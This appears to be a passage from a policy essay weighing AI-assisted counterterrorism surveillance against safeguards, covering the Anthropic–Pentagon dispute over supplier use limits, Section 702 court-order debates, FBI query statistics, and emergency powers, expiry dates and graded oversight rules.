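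A supplier's power to restrict how the government uses its model is a serious concern in counterterrorism. Suppose the FBI believes a bomber will attack one of six cities over the weekend and wants a model to search the travel records of two million Americans. The agency's lawyers consider the search lawful, but it might count as "mass surveillance" under the supplier's contract. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had once told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Few people would want a company's lawyers to decide on a Saturday night whether to allow the search, and voters could not remove them if they decided badly.

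Anthropic replied that it had never tried to control particular operations and accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It regarded its two limits as statements about what its product could safely do. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When a company refuses to sell software for some purpose, the government can still pursue that purpose by other means, and Hegseth said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

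The democratic argument is persuasive about who should write the permanent rules, because companies are unelected and can change their terms when their finances or leaders change. The argument supports buying from another supplier, but not punishing a supplier for criticising the government in public. It also depends on elected officials having set limits. "All lawful uses" is a meaningful limit only if the law covers what AI can do, and Congress has not decided how far agencies may use models to combine Americans' purchased or intercepted data.

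Supplier limits were a weak form of supervision even before the dispute. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so it could not tell whether officials obeyed the contract. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but the company could not see those scores either. An inspector general or a congressional investigator with the right clearance could use the scores to choose which requests to examine. The two limits also gave foreigners little protection, because the surveillance clause covered only Americans.

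NSPM-11 makes it riskier for suppliers to insist on such limits. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that it expects those policies to become contract requirements. A company that depends on government work may decide not to object to a use it considers unsafe.

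The new policy is partly sensible, because the government should not depend on software that a supplier can switch off or alter without the government's knowledge. But a contract can forbid both secret changes and certain uses. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on mass surveillance into law. Those limits would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and an agency that needed an urgent exception could ask a judge instead of a supplier.

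## Do safeguards make counterterrorism less effective?

Some safeguards make counterterrorism less effective. If an agent has to wait for a judge's approval while a bomber is on his way to a station, people can die because of the delay. Other safeguards help an agency find more terrorists with the same staff by removing false positives that would have taken up investigators' time. Whether a safeguard reduces security depends on the tool and the rule, although people on each side of the debate tend to give the same answer for all safeguards.

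### Three positions

Agencies and their defenders want wide discretion. They argue that they have too much data for older methods, too little time, and secrets they can't reveal to justify each step. British officials similarly complained about slow authorisations in 2023. Adam Klein, a former chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), made the case for discretion to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 28 January 2026. Klein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, called letting Section 702 expire "an unparalleled strategic blunder". He also opposed making the FBI get a court order before it searches messages collected under Section 702 for an American's name. He argued that early in an inquiry, an agent may have a suspicion but not the evidence a judge would need, and the search may supply it. Requiring a court order would therefore block searches "just when they are most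 valuable". He added that Russia's services collect such data with none of these restrictions.

A second group thinks good regulation can protect both lives and rights. *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, begins by noting that most states try to prevent attacks and so already rely on prediction. Investigators traditionally work outwards from known suspects, but with AI they can also search data about much of the population for unknown ones. The paper accepts that this intrudes on privacy but does not consider it wrong in principle if the law limits what officials may do with the results. It suggests giving agencies broader access to the less intrusive kinds of public data, in return for direct regulation of how they use that data. It also warns that existing limits can make AI less useful without protecting people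 properly.

The third position is that some uses are unacceptable under any rules. Privacy International argues that safeguards cannot always reduce the risks enough, and names biometrics, social media monitoring and profiling for military decisions among the most dangerous applications. It says governments should not even design AI for counterterrorism until they have shown that they can comply with human rights law. Requiring this proof first makes practical sense, because once an agency has paid for a system and reorganised its work around it, a supervisor who finds a serious fault has to take away something the agency depends on.

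Klein's argument is strongest for the case he discusses, in which an agent looks up one person in messages the government has already collected from selected foreign targets. It is much weaker for a model that scores everyone. The Chatham House argument depends on the words "well-regulated", and many countries have neither the regulation nor a supervisor who could enforce it. Privacy International's rule on design is probably too strict, because an agency can't show that a model treats Somali speakers fairly without building and testing it. A ban on live use until the tests are done would keep most of the rule's protection.

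### Do the tools find threats?

If a tool finds nothing, limiting it does not reduce security. But some of the best public evidence that a tool is valuable concerns Section 702. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (April 2026) concluded that the United States is safer with the programme than without it. Information from the programme helped foreign police arrest people who were planning an ISIS-inspired attack on a concert in Europe. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing included NSA reporting based on information from the programme.

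The Board's staff had access to secret material when they wrote the report, so it is better evidence than a press release. But the agencies supplied the examples, and the Board could not vote on the text because it lacked a quorum. The 63% figure measures how often officials use the programme, not how often it stops an attack, and the briefing covers Russia and China as well as terrorism.

People can support the programme and still disagree with Klein about court orders. In 2023 the full Board concluded that the country was safer with Section 702, and a majority of its members also wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' messages.

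Section 702 collects from chosen targets, so the Board does not class it as bulk surveillance. The record of bulk programmes is mixed. In January 2014 the Board examined the NSA's collection of records of Americans' phone calls and could not identify any threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. Congress ended the programme the following year. In Britain, David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, was more favourable about other powers in his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). His team studied about 60 cases using classified files and found a proven operational case for intercepting messages in bulk, acquiring communications data in bulk and holding bulk personal datasets, but not yet for hacking devices in bulk.

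Those two reviews are useful because they examined what investigators could have found out without the power. Public evidence on AI tools seldom covers this. The French parliamentary delegation's remarks on the country's algorithms and the European Commission's thirteen passenger screening cases do not show whether the same staff would have done better with simpler software.

### Why prevented attacks are hard to count

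Attacks are so rare that even a very good tool might have no visible effect on the statistics. Suppose a country averages four serious attacks a year, and a new AI system would reduce the average to three, which would be a great success. Even without the system, the country would have three or fewer attacks in about 43% of years by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 55 years of data without the system and another 55 with it, and the terrorists, the police and the software would all change in that time.

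Counting foiled plots avoids some of this problem but creates others. A foiled plot might have failed anyway, because the plotter lost his nerve or a neighbour reported him the next day. If an informant, a foreign agency and a model all contributed to one arrest, the sponsors of each can claim credit for it. Agencies also have an incentive to publicise their successes and keep quiet about the months they spent investigating innocent people.

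An agency can measure leads more easily than prevented attacks, because counting leads gives it hundreds of results instead of three or four. It could extend the blind trial of the message ranker against keywords by having investigators follow up the results of both methods. After a year it would know how many leads from each method justified a full investigation, and how many hours it took to find each one. This measure still depends on investigators' judgement of which leads justify a full investigation, and it can miss the value of a method that finds one catastrophic plot every ten years.

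### What a court order would cost

Requiring a judge's approval can delay an urgent search. Suppose the FBI learns on Saturday evening that a man in Denver may attack a concert that night, and an agent wants to search the Section 702 data for his phone number. If she has to write an application and find a judge, the concert may be over before she gets an answer.

An emergency exception would solve that problem, but not the one that worries Klein most. Even with plenty of time, the agent may have only a tip from a colleague who finds the man alarming. If the law required probable cause, which means a reasonable basis in evidence, a judge who answered within five minutes would still have to refuse. The obstacle would then be the standard of proof, which faster paperwork would not change.

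Klein's main example is a plot that the FBI stopped within weeks of running such a search. The search connected someone in the United States to a foreign terrorist group, and the suspect had already acquired the means to attack and chosen targets. PCLOB describes apparently the same case, from 2023, and adds that later searches helped the FBI keep up as the man changed messaging services. Once agents knew of his link to a terrorist group, they could probably have obtained a court order for those later searches. It is harder to tell whether they could have obtained one for the first search, because the public accounts don't reveal what evidence they had before they ran it.

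Requiring a court order for every search for an American would also add many applications. The surveillance court issued 278 orders based on probable cause in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). The FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans that year, about 27 times as many. Congress could reduce the burden by requiring an order only when agents want to read what a search has found. Figures in the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) indicate that fewer than four in ten searches return anything, so this would mean fewer than 3,000 applications. That is still up to ten times the present number, and the court would need more judges and staff to handle them quickly.

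Past disasters support each side's case less than that side claims. Before Nidal Hasan, an army major, attacked Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009, the government had collected his emails to the terrorist cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. Investigators looking into Hasan failed to search the database that held the emails, though no warrant requirement had prevented the search. Klein rightly uses the case to show how much harm a missed search can do. The commission that studied the attack recommended better search tools.

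Klein fears that requiring a court order would rebuild the "wall" that kept intelligence from criminal investigators before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Goitein (2026), in her own *Review and Reform* testimony for the Brennan Center for Justice, replied that the agencies already had ample intelligence about the plot but failed to share it and act on it. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, believed that the attack would probably have been prevented if the agencies "had been talking to each other", as quoted in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*. This failure is a reason to let agents find what the government already holds, but a weak reason to collect more.

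### What happened when the FBI searched less

The FBI's recent history comes close to an experiment on safeguards. In 2021 it changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data rather than opt out. Searches for Americans fell by 93%, from about 3.2 million in the first half of the year to 223,000 in the second. Much of that drop is weak evidence of restraint, because one employee's batch searches for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat made up nearly all of the earlier total. The count was 57,094 in 2023. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American beforehand, and that year's count was 5,518.

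The searches that remained were much more likely to follow the rules. An internal audit of searches from 2020 and early 2021 found that 82% met the legal standard. In the first year after the 2024 law, 98.7% of searches for Americans complied fully, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The audits covered somewhat different kinds of search, so the improvement may not be exactly that large. Most of the remaining violations were slips such as typing errors.

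It is unknown whether the country became less safe. Several officials told the inspector general they were very worried that staff were no longer running searches they should run. They blamed long forms, repeated audits and fear of punishment. A few thought colleagues had decided that searches were not worth the trouble. But none of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves, and the FBI, the Justice Department's lawyers and the inspector general had not analysed why searches fell. The Justice Department also told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through messages by hand instead of searching. If so, the safeguard slowed their work and may have exposed more people's messages.

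FBI search figures are evidence against the idea that approval requirements generally deter agents. Searches concerning politicians, journalists and religious figures need approval from an FBI lawyer or the deputy director, yet they rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the rise to operational need and to staff becoming more familiar with the procedure, although it had not formally studied the question. The increase will also concern people who worry about surveillance of journalists.

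The counts are incomplete. In August 2024 government lawyers learned that the FBI's main system did not record searches made with a filter like the one in the Istanbul example. An article in Just Security argues that the true totals for both 2024 and 2025 are unknown. Goitein suggests that the untracked searches could help explain the fall in 2024, but they can explain a fall only if agents used the filter more than before, and the FBI has no records that would show whether they did. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later changed it to record each use as a search, so part of the reported increase in 2025 may come from better counting.

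Some of the burdens officials described are unrelated to protecting privacy. Two offices audit every FBI search for information about an American, and the approval form is separate from the search system. The inspector general recommended reducing the duplication, and nearly every witness wanted a practice system where new staff could make mistakes without consequences. These changes could make agents more willing to run proper searches, without weakening the rule.

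### Safeguards that find more threats

Investigators' time is limited, so following false leads can cause them to miss real terrorists. Suppose an AI system sends a counterterrorism office 4,000 leads a year, of which 100 are real threats, and the office has the staff to examine only 2,000. If it picks them at random, it will find about 50 of the threats. A supervisor then requires a test, which shows that a rule about recently bought phones produces half of the leads but only five of the real threats. The office drops the rule and can now examine all 2,000 remaining leads. It finds 95 threats instead of about 50, and 2,000 fewer people come under suspicion.

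Dropping the rule means missing five real threats, and an agency with unlimited staff would be right to object. But few agencies have unlimited staff, and screening software can easily produce more flags than anyone can check, as the base rate calculation showed.

An agency that wrongly flags people may also lose the public's help. Police often learn about plots from relatives, neighbours or people at a place of worship, who are less likely to call if they expect officers to treat the whole community as suspects. *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq, 2010) surveyed about 300 Muslim Americans in New York and found that those who thought the police acted fairly said they were more willing to cooperate. The survey measured only stated intentions and didn't concern AI, but an agency that searches a community indiscriminately should at least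 consider the tips it may lose.

Some safeguards harm counterterrorism by revealing its methods, but less than agencies often suggest, because most of the tests in the earlier sections require agencies to disclose their methods only to a security-cleared inspector.

### Emergency powers, expiry dates and graded rules

An emergency power lets an agency act first and get approval afterwards. FBI staff can already skip prior approval if they reasonably believe a search could help reduce a threat to life. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for urgent face recognition. In the Denver example, the agent could search at once and explain herself the next day.

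The objection to an emergency power is that the agency decides what counts as an emergency, and later review can't undo everything. A judge can order the FBI to delete a message, but the agent has already read it. AI makes the problem harder because many systems run all the time, and a government facing a lasting terrorist threat could keep using a message-ranking system under the emergency power for years. The power should therefore cover one search or a few days' use, and the supervisor should publish how often the agency relies on it. If emergencies rise from 2% of searches to 40%, the agency is probably skipping the normal procedure whenever it is inconvenient.

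Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power. Goitein called the expiry of Section 702 "a rare and vital opportunity" to reverse the spread of surveillance without warrants. Klein wants the law to be permanent or, failing that, to last eight years instead of two. He has a point about short cycles, because a vote can fail for reasons unrelated to whether a power works. Tucker (2026) reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* that members of both parties blocked even a temporary extension in June 2026.

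Legislators also need to know what they are voting on. The 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing whether the public can see important rulings of the surveillance court. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that in October 2026, senators and rights groups accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding an overdue ruling while Congress was considering whether to restore Section 702. For an AI system, approval could expire after a year unless the agency delivered new test results. Renewal might still become a formality, but the supervisor would at least have current error rates, and the agency could not keep the system running by withholding them.

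Graded safeguards match the strictness of a rule to the harm a mistake could do. For example, the FBI requires the most senior approval for the most sensitive searches. An agency could apply the same idea to AI. An analyst might be free to use an AI summary to choose what to read next. The analyst might need a second reviewer's approval to put a person on a watchlist, and a judge's approval to search a protest group's messages.

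The weakness is in the lowest grade, where there are few checks and little information about what goes wrong. FBI agents can open an "assessment", an early kind of inquiry, before they have a factual basis for suspecting anyone. According to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules on assessments and has acknowledged that this probably undercounts the violations. An agency could hide a lot of intrusive AI in the lowest grade by calling it preparatory work. Supervisors should therefore inspect a random sample of low-grade uses and move a tool to a stricter grade if its results often lead to stops, arrests or watchlist entries.
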